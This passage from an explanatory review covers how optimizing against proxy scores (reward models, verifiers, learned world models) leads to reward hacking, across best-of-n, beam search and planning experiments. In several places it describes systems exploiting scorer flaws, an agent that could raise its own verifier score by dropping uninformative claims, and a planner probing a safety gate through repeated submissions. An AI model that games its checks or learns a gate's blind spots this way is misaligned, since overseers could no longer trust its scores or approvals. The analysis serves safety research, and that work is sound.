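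Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the same four possible patterns for accuracy on checkable tasks that Khalaf and colleagues proved for the true reward. The ground-truth experiments have so far shown steady improvement and a rise followed by a fall, as well as a plateau.

### Verifiers for images

The choice of proxy is especially easy to see in image generation, because researchers have several automatic scores that measure different things. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports that searching with a verifier can improve generated images across model sizes and tasks. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) applies verifiers to Infinity, which builds an image in stages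 from coarse to fine.

They used three scores. Aesthetic Score rates how attractive an image is and ignores the request. CLIPScore rates how well the image matches the words of the request. ImageReward predicts human preference. For 200 prompts, the researchers picked the best of n images by one score and then measured all three:

| Selection | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
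| None | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Best of 54 by Aesthetic Score | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Best of 390 by Aesthetic Score | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Best of 54 by ImageReward | 6.06 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Best of 390 by ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |

Selecting for attractiveness gives prettier images that match the request less well. Riise and colleagues call this verifier hacking. Selecting by ImageReward did not cause this problem, even with 390 candidates. Selecting by CLIPScore raised both CLIPScore and ImageReward, but made the images less attractive.

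Nearly all the harm from selecting on Aesthetic Score had occurred by 54 images, and going to 390 reduced CLIPScore by only another 0.01. This differs from Gao's curve, where selecting on a proxy helps at first and harms later. Aesthetic Score measures how attractive an image is but not whether it matches the prompt, so selecting on it does harm almost at once. Selecting by a candidate's average rank on all three scores improved all three, but this overstates the method's benefit because the same scores were used for both selection and evaluation. No human judged the images.

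### Whether the decline comes at practical numbers of candidates

A developer might accept all of this but reply that overoptimization in best-of-n hardly matters in practice, because nobody generates 10,000 letters for one tenant. This is a strong objection, since generating and scoring that many candidates takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, a high-end AI chip, to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. That is about 42 minutes per prompt, with a language model far smaller than those in commercial use.

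At smaller n, best-of-n has a good record, including some evidence from human judgements. OpenAI reports that best-of-4 was enough for people to clearly prefer the answers of WebGPT, an early system that searched the web to answer questions. Best-of-64 did better than a version trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests this was perhaps partly because 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites, so the reward model may not fully explain the result.

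But the reply depends on the proxy being decent. With Yu's reward models, results were already past their peak by 512 candidates, and selecting on the attractiveness score had done harm by 54. Reinforcement learning and selection at every step can also apply much stronger selection than best-of-n. Even if no product would use best-of-n with 12,500 or 60,000 candidates, the experiments that did are useful mainly because they show what happens to a proxy under that much selection. They are only a rough guide to other methods.

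The reversals measured with the fewest candidates come from robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm whose policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy proposes up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each. A score gives equal weight to progress on the task and to following safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. The arm carries out a few steps of the highest-scoring movement, and the process repeats. This setup resembles a small version of LeCun's planner, with the simulator as the world model f and the two halves of the score as T and G.

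The researchers then put errors into the simulator that scored the candidates. In one version, object positions were off by around 10 centimetres. In two others, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly. Across 60 tasks, they measured how often the robot finished without breaking a safety rule. Averaged over all tasks and errors, going from one candidate to 75 raised this rate from 43.8% to 47.0%. That was about half the gain from a perfect simulator, which raised it to 49.8%. The flawed simulators achieved a smaller share of the possible reduction in safety violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% of attempts, compared with 4.5% with a perfect simulator.

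Adding candidates made results worse on some tasks. In the hardest group of tasks near people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% at five candidates to 10% at 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases as clear examples of the effect, and the soda figures rest on ten attempts each, so the results show that such declines happen at practical n but not how common they are.

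The study's test of a hard constraint is its most informative part for the dispute between LeCun and Bengio. The researchers took saved decisions from the version with misjudged positions, discarded every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, and picked the one with the most progress from the rest. This rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when there were five candidates and in 161 when there were 75. In each case the simulator had predicted no violation, so a stricter rule based on the same predictions would not have helped.

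Part of that increase may have occurred because the count leaves out decisions in which no candidate looked safe. These become rarer as candidates are added, so more decisions are counted. Even without correcting for this, fifteen times as many candidates produced only 1.7 times as many unsafe choices. If the simulator's errors had given unsafe movements no advantage in the score, the number should have stayed about the same. If every unsafe movement had outscored all the safe ones, it would probably have grown much faster. The errors in this experiment gave unsafe movements enough of an advantage that more search let more of them past the constraint, but not nearly enough for a strong search to exploit the errors almost every time.

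## Why selecting on a proxy can help first and harm later

In some of the best-of-n experiments, the true reward kept rising as researchers added candidates, and in others it eventually fell. The difference depends on the proxy's errors. If a high score is partly due to chance, a larger search still tends to find better outputs. But if the highest scores go to outputs that exploit flaws in the proxy, a larger search helps only until it is likely to find one of them.

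### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal.

The *regressional* kind occurs because a proxy is the goal plus noise. A letter with a very high score probably has both a high value and a lucky error, so it tends to be worth less than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

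In the *extremal* kind, proxy and goal are correlated among ordinary outputs but diverge at extreme scores. Sometimes the proxy is a simplification that only fits ordinary cases, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch of a curve. Sometimes the relationship itself changes beyond a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The invented housing statute is probably an example of the extremal kind. Among ordinary letters, those that cite a statute may well be better informed, and a reward model that learned this could overrate a letter whose statute doesn't exist.

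The *causal* kind requires someone to raise the proxy through an action that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who raises test scores by altering them, without anybody learning more. The *adversarial* kind requires a second agent with different goals who exploits the proxy. The standard story, which may not be true, is that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras.

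Choosing from a fixed set of letters can produce only the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart effect, because the choice doesn't change the letters or how they are scored. A planner can also produce the causal kind, because its candidates are actions. If the kitchen robot's guardrail counts the people in a predicted camera image, a plan that turns the camera to the wall lowers the guardrail cost without making anyone safer.

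Search produces the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect only if the candidates come from an agent that anticipates the scorer. An agent with its own goal that submits plans to Bengio's gate might fit this description. Gao and colleagues did not expect this effect in their experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. But exploits can also occur without intent, as when ordinary programs fooled Reddy M and Karmakar's judge.

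*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an early version of this list, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional category hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The second objection is somewhat persuasive here, because ordinary noise doesn't make extra search harmful.

### Independent errors

Suppose a letter's value V and the scorer's error X are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The proxy score is U = V + X. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so a letter that scores u has value u/2 on average.

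The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top-scoring of 16 letters scores 1.77 × √2, or 2.50, on average and is worth 1.25 on average. The top-scoring of 1,000 letters averages a score of 4.58 and a worth of 2.29.

The score overstates the chosen letter's value by more as the search grows, by 1.25 with 16 letters and by 2.29 with 1,000. But the tenant is still better off with the larger search, which only takes more computation. Halving the score gives an unbiased estimate and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the assistant would pick the same letter. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule gives the expected value for any score, provided that someone knows how large the errors are.

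Noise in the score lowers the value of the selected letter. A perfect scorer would find a letter with a value of 3.24 among the same 1,000. The score is also worse at telling good letters apart. Its correlation with value is 0.71 over all letters but about 0.30 within the top-scoring 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when values and errors are both normal, this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. A falling correlation among the top-scoring candidates therefore doesn't imply that further search does harm.

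### A rare exploit

Now suppose that one letter in 1,000 is an exploit, which is worthless but gets the top score. The scorer is perfect on all other letters, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The assistant writes n letters without an exploit with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the best of them is then worth n/(n + 1) on average. If there is an exploit among them, the assistant returns it and the tenant gets nothing. So:

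expected value = 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

| Letters (n) | Independent errors: winner's score | Independent errors: true value | Rare exploit: true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 2.91 | 1.45 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | below 0.01 |

After a few dozen letters, choosing among more honest ones adds little, but the risk of finding an exploit keeps growing. The expected value peaks at 0.94, near 31 letters. The *hacking threshold* is the optimization strength beyond which more selection lowers the true reward, and here it is about 2.5 nats. Beyond roughly 690 letters, the tenant would do better with a single unselected one.

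If exploits are a share p of all letters, the average value of the chosen letter peaks near 1/√p candidates. With one exploit in a million letters, the peak comes at about 1,000 candidates, where the chosen letter is worth 0.998 on average. If exploits are a thousand times rarer, the assistant can search only about 32 times as many letters before the average value starts to fall.

An ordinary test of the scorer would probably miss the problem. The correlation between score and value over all letters is 0.994. An engineer who checks 100 random letters has a 90% chance of seeing no exploit, and would then conclude that the scorer is perfect.

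The exploit does this much damage only because nothing outscores it. If it scored 0.9, larger searches would rarely select it. Among 100 letters, the chance that no honest one scores above 0.9 is less than one in 30,000. The same condition applies to a planner's guardrail errors.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A real scorer's errors usually vary in size, and the effect of strong selection depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with financial returns. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is very large and the other is ordinary. So when errors are heavy-tailed and values are not, a very large score is probably due to a very large error.

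El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the case where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are independent of value. When the errors follow an exponential distribution, the average value of the selected outputs rises as selection gets stronger and then stays flat, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. When the errors follow a power law, such as one where the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, the average value rises, drops sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection. They call this the strong version.

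The drop happens because a worse letter needs a larger error to reach a given score. Under a power law, the average amount by which errors exceed a threshold is proportional to that threshold. Among letters that pass the cutoff, bad ones therefore tend to score higher than good ones. If the cutoff is high enough, every letter that passes has a very large error, and a letter's quality no longer affects its chances of passing.

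The paper also derives a rough limit on selection for this setting. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14%, or about best-of-7, can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures apply to power-law errors and a bounded goal. If the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1 and strong selection works very well.

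The results get worse when the error distribution depends on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of value, but the worst outputs have the thickest error tails. Strong selection then drives the average value down without limit. An evaluation that reports only the average size of a scorer's errors would not reveal this problem.

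### What heavy tails imply for KL penalties

Developers who train language models against a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. They hope that keeping the model close to the original will keep it where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how this fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, by constructing a model that reaches any chosen average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the original.

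The construction is simple. Take all outputs that score above some high level t and raise their total probability to c/t. Each of them scores at least t, so the average score goes up by roughly c or more. The KL cost is about

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

Let c be 10, and suppose that the original probability of a score above t is 1/t³. When t is 1,000, raising that probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. When t is a million, raising it from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 produces a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the tail were light, such as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

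Nearly all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, a model whose KL divergence from the original is close to zero has almost the same average true reward. "Catastrophic" is therefore a rather strong word for this result, since the model is about as useful on average as it was before training. But a developer who sees an enormous score and a tiny KL might think training had been a great success.

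This part of the argument assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, as it normally does with reward models. It doesn't require errors to be independent of value. It shows that such language models exist, but not that training will find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL are more likely to both grow large. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL limit, where they expect little true gain once the score is already high.

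Replacing the KL penalty with a simple cutoff doesn't solve the problem. If a system accepts any output above a score threshold, and the errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average value of accepted outputs back to its unselected level. Limiting the maximum score rules out heavy tails, but it can distort the objective. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

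Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice, testing two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary generated text looked roughly normal. They then used an optimizer to search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one it found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the original and would score about 0.02 higher on average. These results suggest light tails, though no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

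Light-tailed errors are not enough to make selection safe. In the example with one exploit per 1,000 letters, no error is larger than 1, so the tail could hardly be lighter, but a large search still returns worthless letters. The errors aren't independent of value, because they occur only on letters that are worth nothing. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence likely explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

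### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can measure everything it covers without error and still lead to bad outcomes if it leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which a person values several attributes, such as money, safety and quiet, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another.

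If the machine optimizes until the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective provably ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as any of an omitted attribute remains, the machine can give some up and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. This trade always increases the objective's value, so the machine makes it without malice or error.

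One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers include only those two in the objective.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, for a total of 16, and that nothing can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5 and the total reaches its maximum of 20. The objective has risen from 2 to 10, but it can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The objective and the total are then both 14.1, which leaves the total below its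 starting value of 16.

The possible loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can exceed any given amount if an omitted attribute can go low enough and if, for any level of benefit, the achievable states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that ever more revenue can't compensate people for an ever-worse community.

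The theorem concerns a machine that keeps changing the world for as long as that improves its objective, but best-of-n sampling can only choose among letters the model writes. A quality the proxy omits can therefore fall no lower than it does in the worst letter the model can write. This fits the image experiment by Riise and colleagues, where the harm from selecting for attractiveness soon levelled off.

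LeCun's planner is closer to the machine in the theorem, because it constructs plans and can trade one outcome for another. If no cost term covers the kitchen counter, the robot will put a hot pan directly on the wood whenever fetching a mat would take longer. Adding a term for the counter fixes that case but not the others the designers overlooked.

In the same model, people can do better by changing the objective at regular intervals as the attributes shift, even under adversarial assumptions about how the machine behaves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works that discuss limiting optimization power as a safeguard. A limit is appealing in the recommender example because stopping halfway gives the best possible result, but setting it requires knowing where halfway is.

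### When more search is safe

More search can't return a bad output if the verifier tests exactly the property people want. Formal proof checking comes close to this ideal. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. A sound checker rejects every wrong proof, even if a system submits ten million of them, so further attempts can only improve the chance of finding a correct one. Reddy M and Karmakar's execution verifier had the same advantage on a small scale.

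The weak point is the statement being proved, which people have to write in a formal language and which may not express what they meant. Suppose an engineer wants a sorting program that is proven correct, but formally requires only that the output be in ascending order, forgetting to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is very short. A search for the simplest program with a valid proof will find this useless program almost at once, and the checker will correctly accept it.

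Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give a bound for verifiers that are nearly exact. Suppose the verifier's reported outcomes differ from the true outcomes by a KL divergence of at most ε nats, and the reward lies between −C and C. Then the average true reward is at most C√(2ε) below the average measured reward. If ε is 0.01 and C is 1, the shortfall is at most about 0.14.

But ε has to hold for the outputs the search returns, not just for ordinary ones. In the rare-exploit example, the scorer misjudges one ordinary letter in 1,000, but it misjudges about 63% of the letters that win a search of 1,000. So a low error rate measured before the search doesn't give the developer a usable ε.

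In the other safe case, the generator can't produce exploits or hardly ever does. If one letter in a trillion is an exploit, best-of-1,000 returns one at most once in a billion runs. Selection at every step can raise the probability of an exploit far more than best-of-1,000 does, so the same generator may be safe with one method and unsafe with the other. Even a billion samples without an exploit wouldn't confirm that exploits are this rare.

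*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) found that a failure to find exploits during a search is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model designed machine-learning systems for six prediction tasks and listed claims to explain each design, such as that a certain input was important. The verifier tested a claim by reversing it, for example by removing that input and retraining, and measured how much accuracy fell. In its basic form, the verifier averaged these drops over all the listed claims, so the agent could raise its score by leaving out claims that made no difference. Omitting one such claim from a list of eight raises the average by a seventh.

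The search used a weighted sum of accuracy and the verifier's score to guide later proposals. In the researchers' earlier setup, the verifier's contribution had been less than a tenth of the typical variation in accuracy. They then increased its weight, making the contribution up to 64 times that variation. The agent kept listing about as many claims as before. A different search rule and more proposals didn't change this.

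Lee and colleagues call the null result "largely structural". The feedback included the scores but not the number of claims, and no run had more than 38 proposals, so the search was unlikely to reveal that shorter lists score better. When the researchers explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims, the agent shortened its lists by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks. On those tasks, at least, the generator could produce the exploit, but the search hadn't found it.

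Giving a proxy more weight also differs from searching harder, because it changes which proposal is selected without adding more proposals. If the proposals were independent, picking the best of 19 would amount to about 2 nats of KL divergence, whatever the weight on the verifier's score.

Access to the verifier may matter more than its weight. In another test, the agent could query the verifier up to four times before committing to a design and its claims. On four of the six tasks, it listed fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, although most changes were within the variation between repeated runs. On a credit-scoring task, the verifier's score on data held out from the search fell by about half, perhaps partly because of how it treats small designs. An agent that can resubmit plans to Bengio's gate has similar access, since each approval or refusal gives it information about what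 the gate lets through.

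## Tree search, beam search and planning with learned models

Best-of-n sampling scores only finished answers. In tree search, the system scores partial answers, discards the worst, writes several continuations of each one it keeps, and repeats until the answers are complete. In beam search, it keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step, and this number is called the beam width.

Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. Only one complete solution in 1,024 is correct, so best-of-4 succeeds about 0.4% of the time even with a perfect verifier. A search that writes four versions of each step, and keeps a correct one whenever there is one, succeeds 52% of the time with the same amount of text.

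Selection multiplies across steps, which makes stepwise search a much stronger optimizer than best-of-n. Scoring errors also compound. If the scorer picks a correct step only 90% of the time when one is available, the success rate falls from 52% to 18%. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out that the scorer affects which answers the model can write, as well as which one it returns, because discarded steps don't come back.

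### Beam search against process reward models

To score partial solutions, researchers often use a *process reward model*, which estimates whether a step is correct or how likely a solution that begins this way is to reach the right answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 high-school competition problems. They first trained a process reward model on a public set of human labels, but even best-of-n exploited it easily, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and they were using PaLM 2. They then trained one on automatic labels, which they made by having PaLM 2 finish solutions from each step and estimating how often it reached the right answer.

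With a small budget of complete answers, beam search did much better than best-of-n. As the budget rose toward 256, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-n. On problems that were easier for the model, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search stayed ahead on moderately hard problems, and neither method made much progress on the hardest. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy problems the scorer is already mostly right, so further search mainly amplifies the scorer's quirks. Search produced some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content and others that were only one or two steps long.

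They also tried lookahead search, which simulates a few more steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worst for a given budget, which they attribute partly to its being the most powerful search method. But the simulated steps count toward the budget, so with three steps of lookahead, a budget of 256 covers only 64 candidates. The poor result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that lookahead exploited the scorer more.

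Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for the point where beam search starts to do worse than plain repeated sampling. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. With a single returned solution, beam search with a process reward model led by more than 20 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 16 solutions it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems it trailed by nearly 30 points.

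Coverage overstates the usefulness of repeated sampling, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. Beam search usually kept improving as the number of solutions grew, though more slowly than repeated sampling, so its lower coverage does not by itself show overoptimization. But when Yu, Li and Wang kept eight partial solutions and chose them from a larger set of candidates, coverage stopped improving and in some cases fell. To trace the failures, they finished each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to a correct answer. In searches guided by a scorer that estimates the chance of eventual success, 77% to 89% of failures involved a step where the scorer discarded every workable partial solution.

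In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the researchers corrupted the verifier's scores and found that beam search lost more accuracy than methods that rely mainly on sampling, particularly on one set of science questions.

Stronger search doesn't always do more damage, even with a poor proxy. In the image experiments by Riise and colleagues, beam search for attractiveness over 390 images reached a score of 7.75, compared with 7.19 for best-of-390, and its images were no worse at matching the request. The search completed every candidate image before scoring it, so it never relied on scores for partial images.

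### How wide a beam is useful

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) kept the search method fixed and changed the scorer. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. With a beam width of k, the search generates k continuations of each of the k partial answers and keeps the best k of the k² candidates, so there is no selection at width 1.

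One scorer was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. It costs no extra training, and the search preferred text with low perplexity. The other was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
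| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

At width 4, searching by perplexity lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, while searching with the process reward model raised scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The standard errors are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so either drop could be chance. The results are much better evidence that perplexity failed to help than that it did harm.

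Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a formula. Suppose a pool of n candidates contains one correct step, whose quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The scorer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every candidate. The correct step gets a single draw of noise, but the best-looking wrong step is the luckiest of n − 1, which raises its score by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus equals the quality gap when the pool reaches

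n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit is fewer than three candidates when the gap equals the noise, about eight (beam width 2) when the gap is twice the noise, 91 (width 9) at three times, and about 3,000 (width 54) at four times. Halving the noise can therefore raise the limit several hundredfold, so the paper's advice that developers improve the scorer instead of widening the beam is sensible.

The paper describes n̂ as the size beyond which search degrades performance, but its assumptions don't imply that. With a gap equal to the noise and a pool of 16, far above n̂, the correct step still gets the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. When every candidate's score has independent noise from the same distribution, a better candidate is always more likely to win than a worse one, so the winner is on average at least as good as a random member of the pool. The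 same holds over many steps if quality means the chance of reaching a correct answer from that point, so under these assumptions a very wide beam may waste computation but can't do worse than no selection.

The formula also assumes that the pool contains only one correct step, whatever its size, so every added candidate is wrong. In practice, a larger pool usually contains more correct steps. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption makes the limit conservative, and that search may keep helping beyond it.

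Selection can cause a real fall in accuracy below the unselected level only if the scorer's errors favour bad steps. Perplexity may well have such errors, because bland or repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not it is right. On 25 questions that Mistral got right without selection and wrong at width 4, Dalal and colleagues found that the wrong answers had better perplexity scores. This is weak evidence, since a search for low perplexity tends to return low-perplexity answers even when it helps. The small gaps between candidates' scores are more telling. In 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in one case the search dropped the correct path over a difference of 0.009. These small gaps suggest that perplexity often barely distinguished the best candidates.

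The experiment doesn't test the formula's numbers either, because nobody measured Δ or σ. The paper infers from the results that the useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model. No decline appeared with the process reward model apart from a dip for Mistral at width 3, which may be noise, so the experiment didn't reach this reward model's hacking threshold, if it has one. Beams wider than 4 would have taken too much compute, since a single run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on an A100 chip.

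### Tree search with a learned value

Five years earlier, several of the same researchers had studied a case where the errors did favour bad choices. In *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021), they added tree search to agents that already played Atari games at a superhuman level. Each agent has a *value function*, a network that estimates the future score from a given situation and move. The search simulates every sequence of moves up to a certain depth, rates each sequence by the points collected along the way plus the estimated value at the end, and makes the first move of the best one. The researchers used an exact simulator, so any errors had to come from the learned values.

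Searching often made the agents worse, in some games as bad as random play. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, one agent's value function correctly favoured moving left toward a falling ball. But when the agent searched one step ahead, the situation after moving left had the lowest estimated values, so it moved the paddle right. The agent had mostly moved left in such situations during training, so it accurately gave a low value to what followed, because it was about to lose. It had rarely seen what followed the other moves, and it overestimated the value of those situations.

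The proposed explanation for the general pattern is that value estimates are noisier after unfamiliar moves. Suppose the agent's usual move is worth 10 and its estimate has an error of about 1, while 17 other moves are worth 9 with errors of about 3. The highest estimate among the 17 will average about 14.4. The search then picks the usual move less than 1% of the time, while a random choice would pick it 5.6% of the time. Unequal noise is enough to make search worse than random selection, even if the errors for each move average out to zero. Search hurt performance most in Frostbite, a game with 18 possible moves. In that game, the estimates for the agent's preferred moves had about half the error of the others, and one-step search agreed with the agent's own choice in only 2% of situations.

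The damage was worst at a depth of one step. Deeper searches count more of the real points from the simulator and give less weight to the learned value at the end, because they discount later rewards. The main problem in these games was therefore treating unreliable estimates as equal to reliable ones, rather than searching deeper with an exact simulator. Hallak and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the unfair advantage from the scores of unfamiliar moves, and performance then rose steadily with depth. At four steps, the corrected search more than doubled the original agents' scores in several games and reached about five times the original score in one. They adjusted the size of the correction to get these results. In Asteroids, uncorrected search worked just as well.

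Agents trained with tree search from the start didn't have this problem, because they learned values for the situations the search visits. After two days of training, an agent with four-step search scored 17,929 in Asteroids, while one with one-step search scored 2,093.

### Planning with a learned world model

LeCun's planner can fail because the world model f mispredicts what an action does, or because the cost terms T and G misjudge a state that f predicted correctly. Engineers can tell these errors apart by carrying out a plan in a simulator or in reality and applying the same cost terms to the result. If the actual cost is much higher than the predicted cost, the world model was wrong. If both are low but people dislike the outcome, the cost terms were wrong. The Atari agents had errors only in their learned values, which correspond to the cost terms. The kitchen robot that puts a hot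 pan on the wooden counter also has wrong cost terms.

Recent experiments measure errors of the first kind in models close to the ones LeCun proposes. These models predict abstract features of the next camera image. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner minimizes the distance between the features of the predicted final state and those of the goal. Gradient-based planning starts with a single random sequence of actions and adjusts it. The *cross-entropy method* typically samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distance, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

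*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient-based planning exploits the world model's mistakes. In a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking while the actual distance hardly improved. With the cross-entropy method, there was almost no gap between the two distances. Gradient-based planning solved 68% of the maze problems and the cross-entropy method solved 92%. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the success rates were 42% and 66%.

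Agrawal and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they ran the planner's action sequences in a simulator and trained the world model on what happened, which resembles LeCun's advice for systems that can't predict an action's outcome. This repair raised success in the maze to 88% but made no difference on the other two tasks where they tried it. In the second, they trained the model on states and actions altered slightly to make its predictions as bad as possible. Gradient-based planning then solved 98% of the maze problems and 76% of the Reacher ones. It did at least as well as the cross-entropy method on nearly every simulated task, in about a tenth of the time. They think the second repair worked because it smoothed the predicted cost, leaving fewer false low points where the planner could settle. Each success rate comes from 50 problems, so small differences don't mean much.

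The cross-entropy method isn't safe from this either. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out its current plan after every round instead of only at the end. They used two world models that LeCun co-authored, DINO-WM and LeWM. On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door into another room, success peaked after 11 rounds and then fell, while the predicted cost kept dropping. The table gives the share of problems solved by a single plan, without replanning on the way:

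| Search | Wall (DINO-WM) | Cube (LeWM) | TwoRoom (LeWM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 candidates, best round | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 300 candidates, 60 rounds | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 900 candidates, 30 rounds | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 300 candidates, 30 rounds, with consistency check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

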